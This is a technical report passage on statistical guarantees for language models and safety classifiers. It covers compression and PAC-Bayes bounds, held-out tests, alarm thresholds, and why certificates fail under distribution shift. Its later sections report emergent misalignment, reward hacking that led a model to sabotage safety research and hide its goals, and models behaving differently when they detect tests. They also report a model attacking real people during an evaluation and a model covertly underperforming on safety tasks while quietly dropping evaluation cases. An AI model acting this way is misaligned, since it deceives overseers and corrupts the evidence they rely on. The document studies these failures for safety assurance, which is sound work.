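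The theorem gives no useful bound for ordinary reinforcement learning, because a gradient can carry far more than one bit. For a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each, a single update can carry up to 128 billion bits.

### How many bits reinforcement learning receives

A gradient has room for all those bits, but the rewards used to compute it may supply very few. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that a policy-gradient method learns about one bit per response. The company's own run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each, which gives about 320,000 bits. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is 5.3 million bits. Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter, with 3 million trainable numbers, has room for that many bits, so Thinking Machines expected such adapters to be large enough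 for reinforcement learning. In its experiments, they performed as well as full training.

Although these totals are small compared with the size of a model, they are large compared with the number of prompts. With $k$ one-bit rewards per prompt, the mutual-information limit is $0.59\sqrt k$. This limit is vacuous both for the mathematics run, where it is 3.3, and for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where 16 responses per question make it 2.4 even if no question was repeated.

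*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) points out that a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per response. It carries the full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 99% it carries 0.08 bits, because the result is easy to predict. But with 32 responses per prompt, even that rate gives a bound of 0.95 on the generalisation gap.

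The count again leaves out the prompts. Morris and colleagues argue that the sampled responses are mostly noise and that the rewards carry all the information relevant to the task. This may explain why small updates are enough, but it doesn't give a bound, because the gradient also depends on the text of the prompt, which a model can memorise.

A small adapter limits how much the model can retain from training about both answers and prompts. In the GSM8K experiment of Morris and colleagues, training made three passes over 7,500 problems with four responses per problem, so the rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits. But the 13 trained numbers take up 208 bits, so the model could retain no more than that. The size of the update therefore matters more than the number of rewards for these bounds, as it does for the compression bounds.

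*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tried to measure how much information training stores. An adapter trained on 2,000 examples of three-digit addition stored about 193 bits specific to those examples with supervised fine-tuning and 57 bits with GRPO, at the same accuracy. These figures suggest that training retains much less than the feedback could carry. But using them to bound the generalisation gap would be circular, because they measure how much better the adapter compresses its training answers than comparable unseen ones, which is the gap for logarithmic loss multiplied by the number of examples.

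*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author calls speculative, explains why so few bits can change a model so much. It argues, much as Morris and colleagues do about supervised fine-tuning, that most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to any one task, whereas every bit of reward concerns the task itself. On this view, reinforcement learning works if the desired behaviour is only a few bits away from what the model already does. A compression bound would also be tight in that case.

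### Human feedback as a narrow channel

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) considers how much information human labels can carry. In this model, what a person really wants in a given case (the target) becomes a judgement and then a label. Each stage can lose information about the target but cannot add any, so a label carries no more of it than the more limited stage can transmit. Cao calls this limit, averaged over contexts, the capacity $C$ of this two-stage channel.

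The capacity sets a lower limit on risk. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely targets, each with its own right response, and that a wrong response has a loss of at least $\Delta$. Fano's inequality states that nobody can reliably identify one of $M$ possibilities from much less than $\ln M$ nats of information. It follows that

$$\text{risk}\ge\Delta\left(1-\frac{C+\ln2}{\ln M}\right).$$

With 1,024 targets, a capacity of one bit and a loss of 1 for every wrong response, the risk is at least $1-2/10=80\%$. Reducing the risk to 10% would require a capacity of at least 8 bits per label.

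The number of labels doesn't appear in this formula. In Cao's model, every new case has its own target, and the learner gets one label about it. The learner can use earlier labels to learn how to interpret that label, but they contain no information about the new target.

This is a strong assumption for alignment, where many labels may reflect the same lasting values. If there were 1,024 possible value systems, identifying the right one would take 10 bits. Labels that each independently supplied 0.1 bits about it could in principle provide that after about 100 comparisons. But if two value systems led to the same labels, more labels of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish them. For example, if labellers can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive one, even a million of their choices won't show whether they wanted correctness or persuasiveness.

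For the upper limit, Cao uses a PAC-Bayes bound. The expected KL term is at most

$$nC+nI_0+\rho+\text{(a term for an imperfect prior)},$$

where $I_0$ is the information that the context alone gives about the target, and $\rho$ is whatever the model retains about its sample beyond the true targets, such as labelling errors. The bound divides this by $2n$, so the capacity term does not shrink as the sample grows. For $C$ equal to one bit and all the other terms zero, the penalty is 0.59, as in the naive case. This controls the KL term only on average, and Cao's conversion to 95% confidence raises the penalty to about 2.6.

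The upper limit also applies to a loss computed from labels, while the lower limit applies to a loss computed from true targets. Cao makes the two losses match by defining the label loss as the expected true loss given the label, but computing that requires knowing how labels relate to what people want.

Calculating the capacity requires further assumptions about the distribution of targets and about which kinds of judgement and expression are possible. Cao measures none of these. A rough estimate can be made by assuming that labellers share a true preference but make independent random errors when reporting it. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which would then imply an error rate of 16% and a capacity of 0.36 bits per label. If the model learned only the true preferences, the penalty would be 0.35. If it also memorised the errors, it would retain the other 0.64 bits, and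 the penalty would return to 0.59.

However, agreement doesn't reveal errors that labellers share. Cao suggests that once a model has extracted the useful signal, further training fits the quirks of the feedback channel, and that this may explain sycophancy. But if labellers consistently reward flattery, new labels will favour it too, so an upper limit computed from labels will not reveal the problem.

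Cao's remedy is to increase the capacity, which richer feedback can do. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of written comments could carry about 17,600. Written comments could greatly lower the Fano limit. But if the model retained everything in them, they would also raise the limit on the generalisation gap from 0.59 to 78, so a developer who trains on them would need another restriction, such as a small adapter, to get a useful bound.

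## Certifying safety classifiers, and the comparison with a held-out test

Most of the difficulties so far arise because a language model writes its own responses. Their distribution changes with every update, and someone has to judge how good they are. A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or judge, avoids both problems. It reads a prompt and another model's response and gives a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", so training it doesn't change the responses it reads. People have already labelled several hundred thousand responses, so no reward model is needed. The loss is bounded, because it is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. The update can also be small, because a developer usually starts from a guardrail that already recognises harmful text and only adapts it to a new list of forbidden content.

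### Risk over another model's responses

Lamb and colleagues define the risk of a judge $h$ over prompts $x$ and the responses $y$ of a fixed generator $G$:

$$R_G(h)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim G(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\ell\big(h(x,y),z^*(x,y)\big)\big],$$

where $z^*(x,y)$ is the correct verdict. In practice the correct verdict is a human label. In Egida, one of their four benchmarks, it is the majority vote of five annotators. The certificate therefore limits how often the judge disagrees with the labellers.

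A fixed generator keeps the same weights, sampling settings and system prompt between certification and use. The distribution of prompts must also stay the same, but it may include hostile prompts, such as those in Egida, which consists of attempts to get round a model's safety training. Each certificate applies to the generator behind its benchmark. For BeaverTails, the largest benchmark, the generator is Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Egida mixes responses from ten open models, and OpenAI Moderation contains only prompts.

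### A sharper bound and a shorter adapter

Catoni's bound, as stated earlier, requires the user to choose a temperature before seeing the data. Lamb and colleagues use a later version that holds for every temperature at once. For a judge with a description of $C$ bits, including the header that marks its length, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_G(h)\le\min_{\lambda>0}\frac{1-e^{-\lambda\hat R(h)-K/n}}{1-e^{-\lambda}},\qquad K=C\ln2+\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\delta}.$$

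The extra logarithm pays for the free choice of $\lambda$. With 1,344 examples it costs 4 nats, or about 6 bits. The minimum equals the largest $p$ for which

$$\hat R\ln\frac{\hat R}{p}+(1-\hat R)\ln\frac{1-\hat R}{1-p}\le\frac Kn.$$

This bound is tighter than the square-root form when errors are rare. If $K/n$ is 0.052, the square-root margin is 0.16 regardless of the sample error. The sharper bound is 28.7% for a sample error of 15%, and 5.1% for a sample error of zero.

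Most of $K$ comes from the adapter. Lamb and colleagues start from a version of TinyLoRA in which all the weight matrices in a layer share the same few trained numbers. Their variant, LoRA-GT, adds the single quantisation scale described earlier, which cut the description for Llama Guard 3 8B from 576 bits to 80. A few more bits record the random seed, whether the file is compressed, and which candidate settings the developer chose.

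### Results on five guardrail models

Lamb and colleagues adapted two sizes of Meta's Llama Guard 3 and three of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and computed each certificate at 95% confidence on the same examples they had used for training. They also tried ordinary LoRA and LoRA-XS, which trains a small square matrix for each weight matrix. The ranges below cover the five models, after rounding:

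| Benchmark | Examples | Certificate, LoRA-XS | Certificate, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA-GT | Test error, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 96.1–99.6% | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 88.5–96.5% | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 31.5–39.7% | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 21.3–24.3% | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

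Ordinary LoRA has no certificate column because its bound was vacuous in every case. On BeaverTails its descriptions took 0.8 million to 28 million bits, and even the shortest gives a square-root margin of 0.96.

LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of model, benchmark and loss. The size of the guardrail mattered much less than the length of the update. On Egida, for example, the certificates of the five models were within four percentage points of one another. On BeaverTails, the LoRA-GT certificates were at most 1.8 points above the measured test error, but that error was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than with ordinary LoRA.

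The second loss in those 40 combinations is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the probability the judge gives and the label (0 or 1). It matters when a developer blocks responses above some probability of harm. Lamb and colleagues count all their LoRA-GT certificates for this loss as non-vacuous. But a judge that always answers "50%" has a Brier loss of 0.25, which is lower than all the Egida certificates (0.307 to 0.337) and one of the five for OpenAI Moderation (0.267). The certificates for the two larger benchmarks are all below 0.25, at 0.129 to 0.224.

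Adaptation may not improve the guarantee at all. An unadapted guardrail needs no bits to describe it, so with 1,344 examples its Hoeffding margin is 0.033, compared with 0.157 for an 80-bit adapter. The adapter must therefore lower the sample error by about 12 points to give a better guarantee. With the 300,567 examples of BeaverTails, a reduction of less than one point is enough. Lamb and colleagues report results only for adapted models, so their tables don't show which adapters improve the guarantee.

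### When more compression stops helping

Rounding an adapter more coarsely shortens its description but can increase its errors. Write $\tilde h$ for the rounded judge, $\kappa$ for the length of a description in nats, and $\lambda^*$ for the best $\lambda$ before rounding. Lamb and colleagues prove that rounding doesn't loosen the certificate as long as

$$n\lambda^*\big(\hat R(\tilde h)-\hat R(h)\big)\le\kappa_h-\kappa_{\tilde h}.$$

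The factor $n\lambda^*$ grows roughly like $\sqrt n$, so with more examples, a larger saving in bits is needed to offset the same increase in error.

For a model with 32 layers and one, two or four numbers in each, going from 4 bits per number to 2 narrows the square-root margin by 5 to 10 percentage points with 1,344 examples, but by only 0.3 to 0.7 points with the 300,567 of BeaverTails. Across the 60 LoRA-GT adapters, rounding to 2 bits raised the loss on the certification sample by 0.065 on average, and rounding to 4 bits raised it by 0.004. Without the search for a better scale, the 2-bit figure would have been 0.125. The 6.5-point increase can be worth accepting for the narrower margin on the small benchmark, but not on the large one. This explains the earlier finding that 2 bits worked best on the two smaller benchmarks and 4 bits on the two larger ones.

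### The same labels used as a test set

A developer with labelled examples can also set some aside, train on the rest and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the trained classifier's results on the held-out examples. The strongest objection to compression bounds for classifiers is that this held-out bound is simpler and usually tighter. The same objection applies to RLVR, where testing on 4,096 unused prompts would have given a much smaller margin than the published bound.

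Take the 1,344 examples of OpenAI Moderation. An 80-bit adapter, trained and certified on all of them, has a description of 91 bits with its header. At 95% confidence, its margin in the square-root form is

$$\sqrt{\frac{91\ln2+\ln20}{2\times1344}}\approx0.16.$$

If the developer instead holds out a fifth of the examples, 269 cases, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln20}{2\times269}}\approx0.075.$$

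The held-out margin is less than half as large, and it would be the same for an adapter of any length.

The held-out bound is still tighter when both bounds use sharper inequalities. Suppose the judge is wrong on 40 of the 269 examples (14.9%) in either case. The bound of Lamb and colleagues then gives an upper limit of 28.5% on the true error rate, while the corresponding held-out bound, the Chernoff bound, gives 20.7%. If the loss is always 0 or 1, the binomial bound is tighter still, at about 19%, because it uses the exact probability of 40 or fewer errors at each true error rate.

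Picard-Weibel and colleagues made the same comparison for 14 published PAC-Bayes certificates of neural networks, and the test bound was tighter in 13. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the PAC-Bayes bound was 1.55% and the test bound 1.20%. The exception was a dataset on electricity prices, where the PAC-Bayes bound was 22.3% and the test bound 22.9%. In all 14 cases, the researchers had trained the prior on part of the data and computed the bound on the rest, so a test bound could use that second part without setting aside more data. Lamb and colleagues use no labels to build their prior, so their method has an advantage that those 14 cases did not test.

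Their own experiments allow a more direct comparison, because they also measured every judge on separate test cases. Ordinary LoRA, whose compression bound is vacuous, gets a useful guarantee from those cases. The held-out bounds below use Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence and allow for picking the best of six versions of each LoRA model:

| Benchmark | Test cases | Margin | Held-out bound, ordinary LoRA | Compression certificate, LoRA-GT |
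|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 196 | 0.111 | 20–22% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 336 | 0.084 | 16–20% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 1,925 | 0.035 | 14–15% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 33,396 | 0.008 | 15% | 16.9–22.6% |

The held-out bound is lower for all five models on every benchmark, and it applies to the judge that makes fewer errors. On Egida and OpenAI Moderation, the test cases are a fifth of the original data, which is a normal amount to hold out. If LoRA-GT had also used the 336 OpenAI Moderation cases, its margin would have fallen only from 0.157 to 0.140.

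### Keeping every label for training

Lamb and colleagues reply that labelled safety data are often scarce and that a held-out test takes some of them away from training. The cost depends on how many labels the test needs. In the square-root form, a held-out sample matches the compression margin when its share of the data is

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{C\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

For the 80-bit adapter, this share is 4.5% for a dataset of any size, so a developer with 1,344 examples would need to set aside 61. A developer who has already trained on every label could collect 61 new ones and get the same margin.

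Lamb and colleagues tested this by holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. At small shares the compression certificate was tighter than the held-out bound, by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bound became the tighter of the two at around 10% on those benchmarks and at 1% on Aegis. The lower figure for Aegis fits the formula, since the best adapters there had longer descriptions. For a description of 528 bits, the formula gives a share of 0.8%. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within three points of each other. Lamb and colleagues regard 10% as a substantial share, but on Egida it is only 79 examples.

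Losing those examples would matter if it made the judge noticeably worse. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, found such an effect with very small samples. They studied artificial yes-or-no problems with 30 or 60 examples each and used 80,000 similar problems to learn the best prior, training method and form of bound. Their PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than the Chernoff test bound but looser than the binomial test bound. The tightest guarantee came from training on 40% of the examples and testing on the other 60%. But that classifier's true error was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes classifier with the same split, which could learn from all the examples.

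With a thousand examples and an adapter of a few dozen numbers, there is little sign that holding out data makes the classifier worse. Lamb and colleagues compared two ways of choosing among nine LoRA-GT settings for the smallest Llama Guard. Training on 90% of the data and choosing by the error on the other 10% gave an average test error of 20.9% over the four benchmarks. Training on all the data and choosing by the certificate gave 21.7%. Very short adapters should also lose the least from having fewer examples, because they have so few numbers to fit. The reply that a held-out test uses up training data is therefore reasonable when there are only a few dozen labels, but much weaker for the benchmarks in this experiment.

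### Choosing among many versions

As with the RLVR students, a developer can compare many adapters on the same data and keep the best. Recording a choice among 1,000 settings takes 10 bits. With 1,344 examples, the extra 10 bits raise the 80-bit adapter's margin from 0.157 to about 0.165.

A union bound lets a held-out sample cover selection too. With 269 held-out cases and 1,000 candidates, the margin is

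$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln1000+\ln20}{2\times269}}\approx0.136,$$

which is still smaller than the compression margin for a single adapter. The compression bound has a real advantage when the developer trains new versions in response to earlier scores. It covers any version the code can describe, while the union bound covers only a fixed list.

Choosing by certificate can also lead to a worse judge. On Egida, the adapter with the best certificate had one 2-bit number per layer, a certificate of 39.4% and a test error of 20.4%. The adapter with the lowest held-out error had four 4-bit numbers per layer, a certificate of 56.8% and a test error of 16.8%. The certificate includes a penalty for description length, and with only 792 examples the longer adapter's extra penalty outweighed its better accuracy. A held-out bound has no length penalty, and with 79 held-out cases its margin is 18 percentage points,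 including an allowance for choosing among nine candidates. If the longer adapter's held-out error were close to its test error, its bound would be about 35%, lower than either certificate.

### What description length explains

The third reply is that a held-out bound can't be used to tell which properties of an adapter help it generalise. Two adapters that make equally many errors on a held-out sample get the same bound, even if one has a description a thousand times as long. Lamb and colleagues regard this as a limitation. In their experiments, the order of the adapter types by description length matched their order by certificate in 39 of 40 cases.

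Much of that agreement follows from the formula, which adds a penalty for length. Test error is independent evidence, and it shows the opposite pattern. Ordinary LoRA had the longest descriptions and the lowest test error for every model on every benchmark. Picard-Weibel and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier compression bounds for image networks. They argue that tight bounds of this kind show that compression is a promising idea for studying generalisation, but add little understanding at the level of PAC-Bayes theory.

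As with the RLVR students, a small certificate shows that a very short update was enough, which a test score cannot show. That is useful to know about the guardrail and the task, but a developer who only needs a guarantee does not need this information.

### Setting an alarm threshold

Developers can also use a held-out sample to set the threshold at which a classifier raises an alarm. Many guardrails give a safety score and raise an alarm when it falls below a threshold $\lambda$. A higher threshold catches more unsafe text but raises more false alarms. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study monitors that check a response or conversation as it unfolds and raise the alarm as soon as the score crosses the threshold. They choose $\lambda$ using $n$ labelled calibration cases that were not used in training, and compare two kinds of guarantee.

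The weaker one comes from conformal risk control. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below $\epsilon$, the developer takes the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\epsilon,$$

where $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of safe calibration cases that would trigger an alarm. The true false-alarm rate is then at most $\epsilon$ on average over possible calibration samples. With 200 safe cases and $\epsilon=0.1$, the rule allows 19 false alarms. But in nearly half of all calibration samples, the threshold it picks can have a true rate above 10%.

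The stronger guarantee bounds the rate with high probability, like the other bounds in this report. The developer calculates an upper confidence limit on the rate at each threshold, then chooses the highest threshold whose limit is at most $\epsilon$. With the binomial bound and 95% confidence, this allows only 12 false alarms among the 200 cases. Schirmer and colleagues recommend this guarantee when a single failure is serious and there are enough calibration cases.

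*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses a similar rule to decide which of a model's outputs are reliable enough to release. It tests thresholds in a fixed order, from the strictest to the most lenient, and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure can release outputs with too high an error rate only if the first bad threshold it meets passes the test. This happens with probability at most $\delta$, so no correction for the number of thresholds is needed. However, only the outputs above a threshold count towards the sample size for testing it. With 100 such outputs and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives a margin of 0.14.

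Limiting one kind of error, such as false alarms, does not limit the other, missed unsafe responses. Schirmer and colleagues' monitors kept false alarms within the chosen limits on two datasets of harmful conversations. They caught nearly all the unsafe responses on one dataset, using a classifier trained for it, but fewer than 80% on the other, using Llama Guard's scores.

### Limiting missed attacks

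The certificates of Lamb and colleagues bound the average error, which can be low even when a judge misses many unsafe responses. If 10% of responses are unsafe, a judge that passes everything has an error rate of only 10%. A safety team may care more about the share of attacks that the judge misses.

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) limit that share directly. They use a general-purpose model as the guardrail and change only its written instructions. Their simpler method, CPS, generates 20 candidate instructions from training data, tests each on held-out attacks, and applies the binomial bound to the results. They accept a 10% chance that any of the 20 bounds is wrong and split it equally, so each candidate gets 0.5%. A candidate that misses none of 51 attacks then has a certified miss rate of at most 10%. Among the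 candidates that meet the target, CPS picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests.

Jawad and colleagues tested this on attacks that hide instructions in a model's input, using two judges, two datasets and target miss rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. In four of the 12 settings, CPS certified none of its 20 candidates. Their second method, CRISP, writes new instructions in response to earlier results, so an ordinary union bound over a fixed list doesn't apply.

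CRISP keeps this valid by restricting the information that the search gets from the held-out attacks. For each candidate, it calculates an upper limit on the miss rate from the training data. If the held-out attacks give a smaller upper limit, CRISP returns only the answer that the check succeeded. Otherwise it returns a rounded estimate of the held-out miss rate, and the search must stop after enough failed checks. The proof divides the allowed failure probability among the possible histories of answers, much as the bound for BBoxER counts the possible outcomes of its comparisons.

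CRISP certified instructions in all 12 settings, and every certified miss rate held on separate test data. So the compression bound is not the only way to cover a search that reacts to its own results. But CRISP's protection comes with blocking more harmless requests. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and a 10% target, its instructions missed 2% of attacks on one dataset and let through 58% of harmless requests, while those from CPS missed 6% and let through 84%.

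## Deployment that differs from training, and rare failures

All the certificates so far bound an average over one distribution of cases. An average failure rate of 1% can mean that a model fails on one in a hundred prompts of every kind, or that it fails on every prompt of one kind that makes up 1% of the sample. A claim that a model is aligned usually covers situations that nobody sampled, as well as failures so harmful that even a very low average rate would be too high.

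If no kind of prompt becomes more than $W$ times as common in use as it was in the sample, the failure rate can grow by a factor of at most $W$. Suppose a developer has certified a failure rate of at most 5.9%, and medical questions then rise from 1% of prompts to 20%. $W$ is now 20, and the limit becomes 118%, which is vacuous. For a kind of prompt absent from the original distribution, $W$ is infinite. The coverage coefficient in RLHF and the fixed generator in guardrail certificates address the same difficulty.

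### A labelled sample from the new distribution

Suppose the developer has prompts from the new distribution $\mathcal{Q}$ and a checker that can score the answers. Zhu and colleagues prove that if someone chose the model $h$ without using those prompts, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J_{\mathcal Q}(h)\ge\hat J_{\mathcal Q}(h)-\Delta\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

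where $n$ is now the number of new prompts and $k$ the number of responses to each. This is their Theorem 2. It is Theorem 1 without the description length, because a model fixed in advance needs no union bound. What remains is an ordinary test, like the one on unused prompts described earlier.

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on each of their four students, using the three tasks it had not trained on. With 4,096 prompts and 64 responses to each, the margin at 95% confidence is 2.4 percentage points. In nine of the twelve combinations of student and task, the lower limit on the student's accuracy was above the base model's accuracy. The largest gain was 25.9 points, for the mathematics student on general knowledge. The mathematics and general knowledge tasks both require the final answer in the same kind of box, so some of the gain may come from formatting.

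The Text-to-SQL student did worst on mathematics. Its lower limit was 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy. That gap is larger than the margin, so its measured accuracy had also fallen, by about 1.6 points. This student had the tightest certificate of the four on its own task, but no one could have predicted the loss from it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds fail when the domain changes and no labelled data from the new domain exist.

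### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found a much worse side effect than a slightly lower score in mathematics. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as it was trained to do. But it also gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a set of open-ended questions unrelated to code. The original model never did so. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security.

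A generalisation bound for this training would have held. The model did on new coding prompts what it had learned to do on the training prompts, so the generalisation gap on that distribution was small. The damage was on prompts outside that distribution, which the bound doesn't cover.

Something similar can happen in reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding environments where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage safety research and reason about hiding its goals. After ordinary safety training on chat prompts, it behaved well in chats but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. A certificate computed from chat prompts would have shown a low failure rate without covering the agentic tasks.

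Even a short update can have such side effects. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on narrow sets of harmful advice, such as medical advice, and produced broad misalignment with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter on one weight matrix. That adapter has 18,944 trainable numbers, or about 303,000 bits at 16 bits each. With as many cases as Zhu and colleagues had for Text-to-SQL, an update of that length would have a prompt error of 0.20. A non-vacuous certificate on the narrow task is therefore compatible with broad misalignment elsewhere.

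The adapter is still 39 times as long as the description of the mathematics student. I don't know of any test of whether an update of a few hundred bits can do the same.

A counting argument suggests that a model with a short description could still behave differently in deployment than in training. A short description limits how many models are possible, but not what those models do on prompts outside the training set. If the decoder can produce two models that agree on every training prompt and disagree on all others, a single bit is enough to specify either one.

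A preference for small updates can favour broad misalignment over narrow misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), the same group trained models to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere, which required a KL penalty to keep their responses to other prompts unchanged. For an update of a given size, the broadly misaligned solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one. A Gaussian prior centred on the starting weights would therefore tend to give the broadly misaligned model a tighter generalisation bound.

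The KL penalty in that experiment suggests a more useful check. Pinsker's inequality states that if two distributions have a KL divergence of $K$ nats, the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. A developer can estimate the divergence between the fine-tuned model and the starting model on new prompts without any labels. If it averages 0.02 nats, the fine-tuned model's failure rate on those prompts is at most 10 percentage points above the starting model's. But this helps only if the starting model's failure rate on those prompts is known, and at 2 nats the bound is vacuous because it reaches 100 percentage points.

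### Models that can tell a test from real use

A developer usually tests a model before release, on cases built for the purpose. For the result to carry over, those cases must resemble real use. For a loss between 0 and 1,

$$|R_{\text{use}}-R_{\text{test}}|\le\mathrm{TV},$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If nobody could tell tests from real use, TV would be zero and the test result would carry over exactly. Any method of spotting tests gives a lower limit on TV: the share of tests it flags minus the share of real cases it flags.

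Language models are themselves such a method. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of six models, both in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. TV is therefore at least 33.5 percentage points for every model, and the inequality can't guarantee that results in testing and real use differ by less than that.

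All six models did better in real use than in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. In the test, models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed its purpose, but in only 22.8% of attempts where they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, probably because a model that suspects a trick has a reason to ignore the warning. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to the real ones only approximately, so some of the gap between the test and real use may reflect different tasks.

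These findings cast doubt on the assumption that the sample and the deployment cases come from the same distribution. A developer can't just add a correction, because the direction of the error may vary. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a model's awareness of being tested can make misbehaviour look either rarer or more common than it is. It also reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though its absolute numbers were inaccurate.

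In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes a similar complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. According to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

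During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In simulated repeats, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

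### Sampling from real use

Drawing cases at random from real traffic removes the difference between test and use, at least for traffic of the same kind. Hoeffding's inequality then applies. But someone has to recognise the failures, and a monitor that reads the model's actions and reasoning may miss some. If the monitor catches half of all failures, a certified rate of 5.9% for detected failures allows a true rate of up to 11.8%. The share it catches is normally unknown.

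That share may also be falling. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. These findings cast doubt on the assumption that the developer can observe the loss.

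A bound also covers only the failures that its loss counts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long-running tasks, that failed during internal use in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. Bounds based on those evaluations could all have been correct without covering these failures. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures it had observed.

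### Covert underperformance

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news summary, describes the main experiment. OpenAI made two versions of the same coding tasks, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 percentage points during reinforcement learning.

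The gap remained at 4.7 points after OpenAI removed open refusals and cases where the model decided in its reasoning to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also removed every case with even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes a finding consistent with this explanation, that telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half.

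The experiment shows that wording irrelevant to the task can change performance, so a certificate obtained with one kind of wording may not hold for another. Another problem is that the model may help to produce the evidence. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra filtered out some of the test cases in a safety evaluation without clearly explaining why. The remaining cases are no longer a random sample. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10%, it fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and an assistant quietly drops 60 of the failures. The measured rate is then 4.3%, and Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 8.2%, which is below the true rate.

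### How many trials a rare failure needs

Even with a perfect sample and a perfect grader, low failure rates take a great many trials to certify. If a model fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% limit

$$p\le1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Certifying a rate below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number to about 4.7 million. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version of the formula, which needs 3.7 million trials without a failure. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the fact that the failure rate is low, would need 1.5 trillion.

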